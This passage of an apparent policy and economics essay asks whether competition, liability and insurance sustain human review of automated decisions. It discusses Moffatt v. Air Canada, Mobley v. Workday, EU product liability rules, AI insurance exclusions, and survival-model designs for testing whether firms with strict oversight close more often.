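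A right of appeal avoids some of these problems. As in content moderation, the reviewer only has to do better than the software on contested cases, where the borrower can supply facts the software didn't have. It is also much cheaper. If a review costs $3 and 3% of applicants appeal, the average cost is 9 cents per application, so even under strong competition the bank has little reason to resist the duty. That may be why both the British law and the Commission's proposal kept human intervention on request while loosening the limits on automated decisions.

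But the cost is low only if few people appeal. In 2020, YouTube uploaders contested only about 3% of removals. If the bank's software wrongly refuses 100 people and three of them appeal, even a perfect reviewer leaves 97 mistakes uncorrected.

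## Liability and insurance cover for automated decisions

Article 14 requires companies to arrange human oversight, whereas liability makes a company pay for the harm its mistakes cause and lets it decide how to prevent them. Liability therefore raises L, the company's own loss per error, in the first section's condition for keeping a reviewer.

Evidence of human review can also help a company in court, but how much it helps depends on the type of case. In a negligence case, the company loses only if it failed to take reasonable care, so it can defend itself with records of careful checks. Under strict liability, which covers many defective products, a company can lose no matter how careful it was. In discrimination cases, a software supplier can point to a human reviewer to argue that someone else made the decision.

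### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt used Air Canada's website to look for flights from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot said that customers who had already traveled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of getting their ticket. It also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid full fare both ways and applied in time, but the airline refused the refund. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ruled on the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

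Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The airline also relied on contract terms but did not submit them, so a company that did might have had a stronger case.

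Air Canada had to pay C$812.02. Of this, C$650.88 was the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares, and the rest was interest and tribunal fees. Not counting staff time, losing cost the airline only C$161.14 more than honoring the chatbot's promise would have.

An award this small is unlikely to justify the cost of a reviewer. Suppose an employee checks each of the chatbot's answers before the customer sees it, at C$1 per answer, and catches 40% of the wrong ones. If every wrong answer cost the airline C$812, the checks would save money if more than about one answer in 325 were wrong. But few people go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. If only one misled customer in 50 did, each wrong answer would cost the airline about C$16 on average, and the checks would save money only if more than 15% of answers were wrong.

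Air Canada also had a cheaper way to avoid the next claim than human review. In February 2023, an employee admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. One correction can prevent the same mistake for every later customer. Liability gives a company a reason to make fewer mistakes, but the company can do that by improving its software instead of adding a human reviewer.

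Moffatt had also phoned the airline on the day of the first booking and asked an employee how large the discount would be. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned applying after travel.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

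In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a job applicant alleged that Workday's screening tools discriminated, and Workday replied that it only supplied software. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let much of the case continue because Workday might be the employers' agent, since they had handed it part of the job of rejecting applicants. One of Mobley's rejections came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., which made it plausible that software had decided. Lin wrote that distinguishing between software and human decision-makers could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". At that stage she had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

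The case now depends on whether the applicants can sue as a group. They asked the court for permission in September 2026, arguing that individual lawsuits would be too expensive and complex to be realistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). Their main argument, according to the law firm Duane Morris' podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, is that Workday used the same screening system for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether the system disadvantages protected groups.

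On November 10, Workday opposed the request and asked Judge Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had already joined the age discrimination claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of those who joined. It argues that each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine Workday's role job by job. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

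The recruiters therefore help Workday by letting it attribute the rejections to somebody else and by making the rejections look too varied for a single trial. If 15,000 people each won $5,000, an amount chosen only for illustration, Workday would owe $75 million, but it would owe $100,000 if the group broke up and 20 of them won the same amount in separate suits.

Workday told ITPro that its tools have "human oversight at their core" and that customers keep full control of hiring (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*). If that defense works, software suppliers will have good reason to leave the final click to a recruiter. They will have less reason to make sure the recruiter reads the application, although the defense would be weaker if the recruiter obviously didn't.

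Rejected applicants could still sue the employers, but Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a translated Reuters report, says there have been few lawsuits over employers' use of these tools, possibly because many applicants don't know that employers use AI. Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims since October 1, 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

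### The EU's new product liability law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A company that develops software for its own use also counts as a manufacturer.

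Suppose a hospital buys software that reads scans. The software misses a tumor, a radiologist signs the result without looking closely, and the patient gets treatment too late. Under Article 13, the software company cannot use the radiologist's mistake to reduce what it owes the patient, though national law may let it recover some of the money from the hospital. A nominal reviewer therefore gives the company little defense against the patient's claim, while a reviewer who catches mistakes helps it much more by preventing the injury.

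The company can still make one argument that relies on the reviewer. Courts must consider a product's instructions when they decide whether it is defective, so the company could say that its software is safe if a radiologist checks every scan, as the manual requires. But courts must also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, so the patient could reply that automation bias among radiologists is predictable.

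The directive also makes a case easier to prove. If the patient shows her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a high-risk system that people cannot properly oversee might be presumed defective under this second rule, although courts have yet to decide.

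However, the directive does not cover most of the decisions discussed so far, such as a wrongly refused loan, a deleted post or Moffatt's plane fare. It lets people claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of personal data files.

A second proposal, the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), covered fault-based claims and would have linked liability to human oversight more directly. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, if a person suing the provider of a high-risk system showed that its design did not allow effective human oversight, the court could have presumed that this failure led to the harm. Another firm, Pinsent Masons, notes that users of AI would have had to monitor it as the instructions required.

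The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal, as LexisNexis' *EU product liability for AI and software* (2025) discusses. People who lose money or a job opportunity because of a careless automated decision must therefore rely mainly on national law, discrimination law or the GDPR.

### What an insurance exclusion does

A company can insure itself against liability, which weakens its reason to keep a human reviewer. Suppose a shop's chatbot gives a customer the wrong instructions for mixing pool chemicals. The fumes injure him, and he sues and wins $200,000. If the shop's insurance has a $5,000 deductible, the shop pays $5,000 plus any later increase in its premium. If the policy excludes harm caused by AI, the shop pays the full $200,000.

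Suppose one answer in 10,000 leads to a claim like this, and a reviewer would catch 40% of the dangerous answers at a cost of $3 per check. Each check saves the shop an average of 20 cents if it is insured and $8 if it isn't, so it hires the reviewer only when it has no insurance. An exclusion can therefore protect human oversight, though the shop might prefer to switch the chatbot off.

For years, most policies did not mention AI, and companies relied on their ordinary cover. The law firm Fenwick reports that insurers are now replacing this uncertainty with explicit terms, more often to exclude AI than to include it. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, released three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes them:

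| Form | What it removes from a business policy |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in a separate policy for finished products and completed work |

Verisk defines generative AI as a system that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. That definition clearly covers a chatbot but may not cover software that only scores loan applicants. General liability policies don't normally pay for purely financial losses like Moffatt's, so Verisk's forms matter most where AI could contribute to a physical injury or a defamation claim. Jones Day (2026) notes that other policies, such as cyber insurance and cover for technology companies' professional mistakes, may still pay for some AI losses.

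The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone, whether or not the AI generates content. Agent Liability EU, a guide for businesses, says the exclusion also applies to policies that protect directors and those that cover professional errors.

No reliable count of how many insurers have adopted these exclusions seems to exist. The most quoted figure is George Lewin-Smith's prediction that 95% would use Verisk's forms immediately. He co-founded Testudo, which sells insurance for the losses those forms exclude.

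### Whether insurers reward human review

If insurers charged companies less for having effective human review, or refused to cover companies without it, companies could keep human reviewers even if no law required them. A reviewer who lowered the premium by more than his wages would save the company money and give it an advantage over competitors.

Verisk's exclusions don't seem to work this way. The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that the broadest form may apply even if AI was only one of several causes of a loss. Insurance Business' *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* gives the example of a builder who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the builder could lose cover for that claim. Checking the estimate could prevent the loss, but neither article suggests that a check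 would keep the claim covered.

Specialist insurers have more reason to care about reviewers, because they pay when the AI is wrong. Independent Agent reports that Munich Re, a large reinsurer, and Armilla, which sells policies through the Lloyd's of London insurance market, have introduced cover for generative AI. Testudo planned a policy that would cover injuries, defamation, copyright claims and financial losses caused by AI errors, so it could apply to a case like Moffatt's. At first, Testudo would not insure companies that develop or customize AI models.

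Testudo advertised that its policy would involve no "invasive, time-consuming audits". That makes the policy easier to buy, but without an audit Testudo would find it hard to tell effective human reviewers from those who are reviewers in name only. It could still ask about human review on an application form. Published summaries of these products mention no discount or requirement for human oversight, but the full policy wordings and pricing rules could contain both. Comparing those documents would be one of the most direct ways to test whether the market protects human oversight.

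Competition may discourage insurers from imposing such conditions. Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026) reports that cyber insurance prices worldwide fell 4% in the third quarter of 2026, the thirteenth quarterly fall in a row, and that customers were pushing for broader cover. An insurer that insisted on expensive human review could lose customers to one that didn't. Serious accidents make insurers more cautious. Michelle Worrall of the cyber insurance company Resilience said that many insurers had "really tapped their brakes" since AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and that she expected their terms for AI to keep changing.

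### Why liability might not protect reviewers

Damages may be too small or too rare to change what a company does, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Moffatt won a few hundred dollars, few rejected applicants have sued over AI, and the health insurance lawsuits are still undecided. Penalties for small violations can add up if someone can sue over all of them at once. Claims Journal reports that a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay a $25 billion civil penalty for more than 43 million violations of consumer protection law, or about $580 each. Meta says it will appeal, and the case was not about removing human reviewers.

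Limited liability also caps what a company can lose, since its owners don't normally have to pay its debts. If the shop with the chatbot has no insurance and only $50,000 in assets, the most it can lose is $50,000 rather than $200,000. Each check then saves $2 instead of $8, which is less than the $3 the reviewer costs, so the shop drops the reviewer. The Product Liability Directive addresses part of this problem by letting governments set up funds for victims when the company responsible is insolvent. None of the cases covered here shows a company dropping reviewers because bankruptcy limited its losses, so this objection is still theoretical.

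A company might also keep a person mainly to take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its maker. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

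Such a reviewer could survive strong competition because his signature costs the company little, but the oversight would be nominal. He would not usually save his employer much in damages, since employers generally have to pay for their staff's mistakes at work. Blaming the reviewer helps a company more when he works for somebody else, as the recruiters who use Workday's software do. Workday and UnitedHealth have both told courts that people, not software, made the disputed decisions. Those statements fit Elish's idea, but the companies would say the same if those people had reviewed every case carefully.

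Liability could even lead companies to remove human reviewers once AI makes fewer mistakes than people. Suppose software gets 100 of 10,000 decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects 40 of those mistakes but wrongly overrules 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions, which adds 99 new mistakes and raises the total from 100 to 159. If each mistake costs the company $1,000 in damages, the reviewer adds $59,000 to its losses, in addition to his salary. Doubling the damages would double that $59,000.

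In the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, people given the final say tended to make results worse when the AI was better than they were. There is less support for the idea that a company could be held liable for this, because none of the rulings described here penalized a company for letting a person overrule better software. A company worried about such lawsuits could also keep its reviewers for appeals only.

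## How to test whether automation predicts survival

Case histories can't settle the competition claim, because each company changed many things at once and nobody can observe how it would have done with more or fewer reviewers. Lemonade automated claims handling while expanding in pet insurance and spending heavily on advertising. X cut its moderators and changed its rules at around the same time.

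A few surviving companies are also weak evidence about the odds of survival. Suppose strict oversight raises a firm's yearly risk of closing from 7% to 9%. After ten years, about 39 of every 100 strict firms would survive, compared with 48 of every 100 other firms. A journalist could find dozens of healthy firms in either group. To detect the difference, a researcher would have to follow hundreds of firms, including those that fail, and record how carefully each one checks its software.

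### Scoring automation and oversight separately

A firm can be highly automated and still have a lot of human oversight. One lender may have software propose every decision and staff check each one, while another has staff decide half its applications and software decide the rest unchecked. On a single scale from "human" to "automated", the second lender would look more human, even though nobody checks its software.

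Automation (A) could be measured as the share of decisions that software makes or proposes. Oversight (O) needs several measures: the share of those decisions that a person reviews, the time spent on each review, and the override rate, which is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes. A low override rate can mean that the software is accurate or that reviewers approve decisions without reading them, so the researcher also needs to plant errors and count how many are caught, as an inspector could do under Article 14.

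In this invented example, each lender makes 10,000 decisions and its software gets 200 of them wrong.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 80% | 20%, chosen as the riskiest |
| Time per review | 5 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Errors among the reviewed decisions | 160 | 120 |
| Share of those errors caught | 5% | 50% |
| Override rate | 0.1% | 3% |
| Share of all errors caught | 4% | 30% |

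Lender B reviews a quarter as many decisions as Lender A but catches more than seven times as many errors. A study that counted only reviewed decisions would wrongly rank Lender A's human oversight above Lender B's.

Existing surveys measure automation much better than this kind of oversight. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to ask factories both what they used AI for, such as quality control and sales forecasting, and which AI technologies they used, such as machine vision. A manager who knows that the forecasting software uses AI may not know what kind. Researchers could also ask managers how many of the software's decisions employees check and change, but managers may overstate the answer. The software's logs of who opened a case, and for how long, would be more reliable.

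### A model of which firms close

Medical researchers use survival models to estimate how a treatment changes patients' risk of dying. The same model works for firms:

h(t) = h0(t) exp(βA + γO + δX)

Here h(t) is the hazard, the risk that a firm still open at time t closes soon after. The baseline hazard, h0(t), is the risk for a firm that scores zero on everything else in the model. X stands for other characteristics that affect survival, such as size, age, debt and industry. The researcher estimates β, γ and δ from the data.

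A positive γ would support the competition claim, because it would mean that among equally automated firms, those with more oversight are more likely to close. A negative γ would mean that firms with more oversight last longer. The sign of β does not test the claim, because even if β is negative and automated firms survive longer, they may have kept all their reviewers.

If O is 1 for a strict firm and 0 for any other, exp(γ) is the hazard ratio between them. A hazard ratio of 1.3 means that strict firms close at a rate 30% higher. With two groups of equal size, the number of closures needed to detect a given ratio is

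closures = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln of the hazard ratio)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists. For a ratio of 1.3, the study needs about 456 closures. If 8% of firms close each year, that takes about 5,700 firm-years, or about 800 firms followed for ten years, since a firm adds no more years after it closes. A ratio of 1.1 would take about 3,450 closures and 43,000 firm-years.

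There are too few large social networks for a survival study, but one might be possible for lenders, insurance brokers or software companies. The researcher would have to record mergers separately from failures, because a merger can follow a disaster, as Knight Capital's did, or be the profitable sale of a healthy start-up.

Closures would also remove oversight slowly. If half of all firms are strict, and 9% of strict firms and 7% of the others close each year, strict firms will still be a quarter of the survivors after 50 years, assuming no firms enter or change their practice. For oversight to disappear within a decade or two, the difference in closure rates would have to be much larger, or strict firms would have to shrink as well as close, or copy their rivals. A good study would therefore track market shares and changes in practice too.

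### Adding rivals to the model

Another gap in the model is that γ can be positive for reasons unrelated to competition. To rule these out, the researcher needs to know how many rivals without oversight each firm faces.

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, built a measure of this kind for French manufacturers and industrial robots. For each market in which a firm sells, they multiplied that market's share of the firm's sales by the share of the market held by rivals that had bought robots, and added up the results. A researcher could replace robots with the removal of human review. If an insurer earns 70% of its premiums from cars and 30% from homes, and rivals without reviewers hold 20% of the car market and 50% of the home market, its exposure is

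E = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29

The model would then include E and the product O × E. If the claim is true, the coefficient on O × E should be positive, because oversight should endanger a firm more as more of its rivals drop it. If firms with strict oversight close just as often where no rival has dropped its reviewers, something else is probably causing the closures.

### Splitting the change in an industry

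Market shares and review rates can show how much of a decline in oversight came from selection and how much from change within firms. This example has two firms:

| | Market share before | Market share after | Decisions reviewed before | Decisions reviewed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict firm | 50% | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Lax firm | 50% | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Weighted by market share, the average review rate falls from 50% to 36%, or by 14 points. The researcher can split the fall in two:

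selection = sum of (change in market share × earlier review rate) = −0.1 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = −6 points

within firms = sum of (later market share × change in review rate) = 0.4 × (−20) + 0.6 × 0 = −8 points

The split depends partly on convention. If the researcher instead averages the earlier and later figures, selection accounts for 5 points and change within firms for 9. It is therefore best to choose the method before seeing the data. Firms that open or close between the two dates need separate terms.

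The 8 points within the strict firm may still be due to competition, if the firm cut its reviews because it was losing customers. The timing of the cuts can help test this, because a firm under pressure from rivals should cut its reviews after its exposure E rises, while a firm that only wants to save money might cut them at any time.

Acemoglu and his co-authors used a related method to study the labor share, the part of a firm's value added that goes to its workers. The labor share of French manufacturing as a whole fell by 0.93 percentage points between 2010 and 2015, while the unweighted average across firms rose by 2.37 points. The difference came from a term that compares large firms with small ones.

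Much more of the decline came from robot adopters that were already large and reduced their own labor shares than from the growth of adopters, which explains only 0.14 points. That term is therefore not a measure of selection, in which firms with low labor shares take over the market. Oversight could decline the same way, with a few big firms dismissing reviewers while hardly any customers change supplier.

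### Which came first?

Successful firms can afford new technology, so automation may predict survival in a study only because the firms that automated were already successful. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020) found in *Robots and Firms* that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots were already larger and more productive than the rest. Acemoglu et al. (2025) report that robot adopters are often on a different trend from other firms. Bonfiglioli and co-authors report that firms imported robots after periods of expansion.

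AI may differ from robots in this respect. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that US factories' earlier productivity did not predict their use of AI.

The bias could make oversight look either helpful or harmful to survival. A lender that is running out of money may dismiss its reviewers a year before it closes, so weak oversight seems to have caused the closure. Another lender may hire reviewers after a scandal and then close because of the scandal, which makes strict oversight look dangerous. Measuring oversight two or three years before the outcome reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because a firm can be in trouble for longer than that.

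Economists often look for an instrument, something that changes the practice they are studying but affects the outcome in no other way. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) used firms' old hiring links to universities as an instrument in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*. Some firms had long recruited from universities that happened to be strong in AI research, so they could hire AI specialists more easily once businesses began to want them.

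McElheran and her co-authors' instrument was whether a factory's managers reported a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. This is less convincing because managers who understand AI may also run their factories better in other ways, although the study controls for education and management practices.

A change in a supplier's default settings, such as Anthropic's switch to auto mode in Claude Code, might provide a way to test the effect of oversight. A researcher could compare firms that lost their approval prompts this way with similar firms whose settings stayed the same.

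### Firms missing from the data

A study that leaves out closed firms can get the answer backwards. Suppose 100 firms drop their reviewers and 100 similar firms keep them. Of the firms that drop them, 30 close and the other 70 grow by 20%. Of the firms that keep them, 10 close and the other 90 grow by 5%. Among survivors, dropping reviewers looks better. But if every firm started with 100 customers, the firms that dropped reviewers now have 8,400 customers in total, compared with 9,450 for the firms that kept them.

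The French robot study included only firms that were active throughout 2010 to 2015, so its estimates of how adopters' competitors fared leave out any that went out of business. The paper acknowledges that its split of the labor share also ignores firms that open or close. McElheran and colleagues found that early AI users later grew faster, but they too state that this result is conditional on survival.

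### Natural experiments

Some events change how much oversight firms have for reasons unrelated to how well they are doing. The state laws on health insurance denials are promising because they start on different dates. When dates are staggered, a simple before-and-after comparison can go wrong because it may compare states that adopt a law later with states that already have one. A stacked design avoids this. For each starting date, the researcher compares the states that adopt a law with states that don't yet have one, then pools the results. In *AI and Productivity*, Acharya, Shao and Xu used a stacked design to study whether firms that installed AI products went on to patent more.

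These laws also allow a sharper test of the competition claim. Before a law takes effect, a careful insurer pays for reviews that its rivals skip, but afterwards every insurer the law covers has to pay for them. If the careful insurer had been losing customers because of its strict oversight, it should then stop losing market share or win some back. The test works only if the law makes rivals review properly, because rivals that comply by signing denials without reading them still have lower costs than the careful insurer. The researcher therefore has to measure how many errors the rivals' reviewers catch.

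Now that Britain has loosened its rules on automated decisions, a researcher could also follow lenders there and in the EU to see whether the British ones cut their human reviewers faster. Britain still restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data, so those decisions could serve as a check on whether the looser rules caused the change. But British and EU lenders rarely compete for the same borrowers, so this comparison would show how the law affects oversight and costs, and much less about which firms survive. Software suppliers that sell in both markets would be a better group for studying survival.

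Emergencies can also remove people suddenly, as the pandemic did on the New York trading floor and among YouTube's reviewers. These cases are good for measuring what those people contributed, because managers did not choose the timing to suit their business. They are too short to measure survival, because few firms close after two bad months.

### Organizations that cannot go bankrupt

Checking too many decisions doesn't cause a tax office to close. So for public agencies, the researcher can use the same survival model but count the end of effective review as the event, instead of the end of the organization. The model then estimates how long effective human review lasts after an agency starts using the software.

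The most useful comparison would be between public and private organizations that use similar software for similar decisions, such as hospitals that read breast scans. If public hospitals drop the second human reader as quickly as private ones that compete for patients, lower costs or better software is enough to explain the change without competition. If private hospitals drop the reader much sooner, competition is a more likely cause, though the researcher would have to rule out differences in budgets and staff contracts.

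Delays may also lead a government to cut an agency's budget, give its work to a contractor or replace its managers. If agencies with strict review suffer these losses more often, they face something like competitive pressure even though they have no rivals. The researcher should also record how often appeals succeed, because an agency that keeps its budget while making more mistakes has not necessarily done well.

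### What happened to the rivals of firms with robots

The closest existing evidence on survival comes from industrial robots. Koch and his co-authors used a yearly survey of about 1,900 Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Their theory explains how automation by one firm can close another:

1. The most productive firms gain the most from robots, so they are more likely to adopt them.
2. Robots lower these firms' costs, so they produce more and take a larger share of the market.
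3. The least productive firms can no longer make a profit, and they close.
4. Other firms without robots survive but lose sales and employ fewer people.

The data fit most of this. Adopting robots raised a firm's output by almost 25% within four years and its employment by around 10%. When the share of an industry's sales made by firms with robots rose from zero to half, firms without robots lost about 10% of their jobs.

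The evidence on closures is much weaker. In the simplest analysis, the same increase in robot use raised the yearly chance that a firm without robots would close by about 1.6 percentage points. That result was statistically significant only by a loose standard, and not even by that standard after the researchers added controls. With another measure of robot use, the result was significant only with the controls. Koch and colleagues describe exit rates as "significantly higher" in their introduction but later call the same results "some weak evidence", which is the fairer description.

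The French study found a similar effect on rivals' jobs. Only 598 of its 55,390 firms bought robots between 2010 and 2015, but they were large and accounted for 20% of manufacturing employment. When a firm's exposure to robot-using competitors was 10 percentage points higher, its employment fell by 2.5%. Its value added fell by 2.1%, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

Both studies support the idea that firms lose business when rivals automate, but they don't show that firms lose business because they oversee automation. A factory that refuses to buy a welding robot misses nearly all of the robot's savings, while a factory that buys one and pays an inspector to check the welds gives up only the inspector's wages. Overseeing automation should therefore usually cost a firm less than refusing to automate, except where delay is very expensive, as in high-frequency trading.

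### Firms that use AI

Babina and colleagues measured AI investment by counting workers with AI skills in millions of résumés. Among US public companies, an increase of one standard deviation in AI investment between 2010 and 2018 was associated with 19.5% higher sales and 18.1% higher employment. The companies that invested more had not been growing unusually fast beforehand, and their extra growth appeared after two or three years. It was stronger in companies that were already large.

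The growth came from new products. AI investment was not associated with higher sales per worker or with more patents for cheaper ways of working, and Babina and colleagues conclude that replacing labor was not the main cause of the growth. If they are right, these companies probably didn't grow by dismissing the people who checked their decisions.

More recent work suggests that AI has begun to raise productivity as well. According to a summary by ITIF, a US think tank, an August 2026 working paper found that sales per worker grew by an extra 6.2 percentage points from 2018 to 2024 in firms whose share of AI workers grew one standard deviation faster. Morse and Nain (2026) find that firms whose innovations incorporate AI grow faster in output and employment, but not mainly through automation. These results make it more plausible that firms without AI will fall behind. However, the firms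 that did better in both studies could include some that use AI and check it carefully.

In the US factory study, factories that used more AI were less productive at first, by 1.33% for each standard deviation of AI use. The instrumental-variable estimate was a loss of about 44%, which the researchers think applies only to factories whose use of AI depended on having the expertise. Among older factories, roughly half the loss was associated with dropping structured management practices, such as tracking performance and setting production targets.

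This is the closest any of these studies comes to oversight. It suggests that a firm can hurt itself by giving up human routines as it brings in AI. But setting production targets is different from reviewing a machine's decisions, and the survey dates from 2021, before generative AI was widespread.

### Profitable firms and efficient firms

Markets favor profitable firms, which are not always the most efficient. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson separated profitability from efficiency in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* by looking at prices. Most earlier studies had measured productivity by revenue, so a business that charged high prices looked productive even if it produced less with the same resources.

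Without price data, a researcher may misread what competition selects for. A strict lender might process eight loans per hour of staff time and earn $50 on each, while a lax one processes ten and earns $35. The strict lender is slower but takes in $400 an hour against $350, perhaps because borrowers trust it. A researcher who measured only speed would expect it to fail. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* raises the possibility that new businesses displace older ones that are less profitable but no less productive.

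A health insurer that wrongly denies treatment may be more profitable than a careful one without being any better at its job. To find out whether competition removes useful oversight or only wasteful checks, a researcher would need each firm's prices and error rates, and a record of who paid for the errors.

### Results that would refute the claim

The researcher should publish the tests and thresholds before collecting the data. The study should cover only tasks in which the software makes no more mistakes than the staff on the same cases, so that nobody can explain away the result by saying the AI was not yet good enough. The people judging the answers should not know which ones came from the software.

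| Test | Result that supports the claim | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Survival model | Strict firms close more often, especially where many rivals have dropped oversight | Strict firms close no more often, or less often, whatever their rivals do |
| Market shares | Strict firms shrink, or cut reviews after rivals do | Strict firms hold their share without cutting reviews |
| New legal duty | Firms that were already strict win back customers | Their market share does not change, although rivals now review properly |
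| Public and private organizations | Private ones facing competition drop review sooner | Agencies and monopolies drop it just as soon |

An estimated effect close to zero counts against the claim only if the study was large enough. With 456 closures and an estimated hazard ratio of exactly 1.0, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.83 to 1.20. That would rule out a 30% higher risk of closure for strict firms, but not a 10% higher risk. Ruling that out as well would take about 1,700 closures.

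Supporters and critics should also agree in advance on how to read a mixed result. Strict firms might do worse than competitors where customers can't see mistakes and better where they can. That would refute the claim that competition always removes oversight, but it would support the first section's narrower rule about hidden and visible errors.
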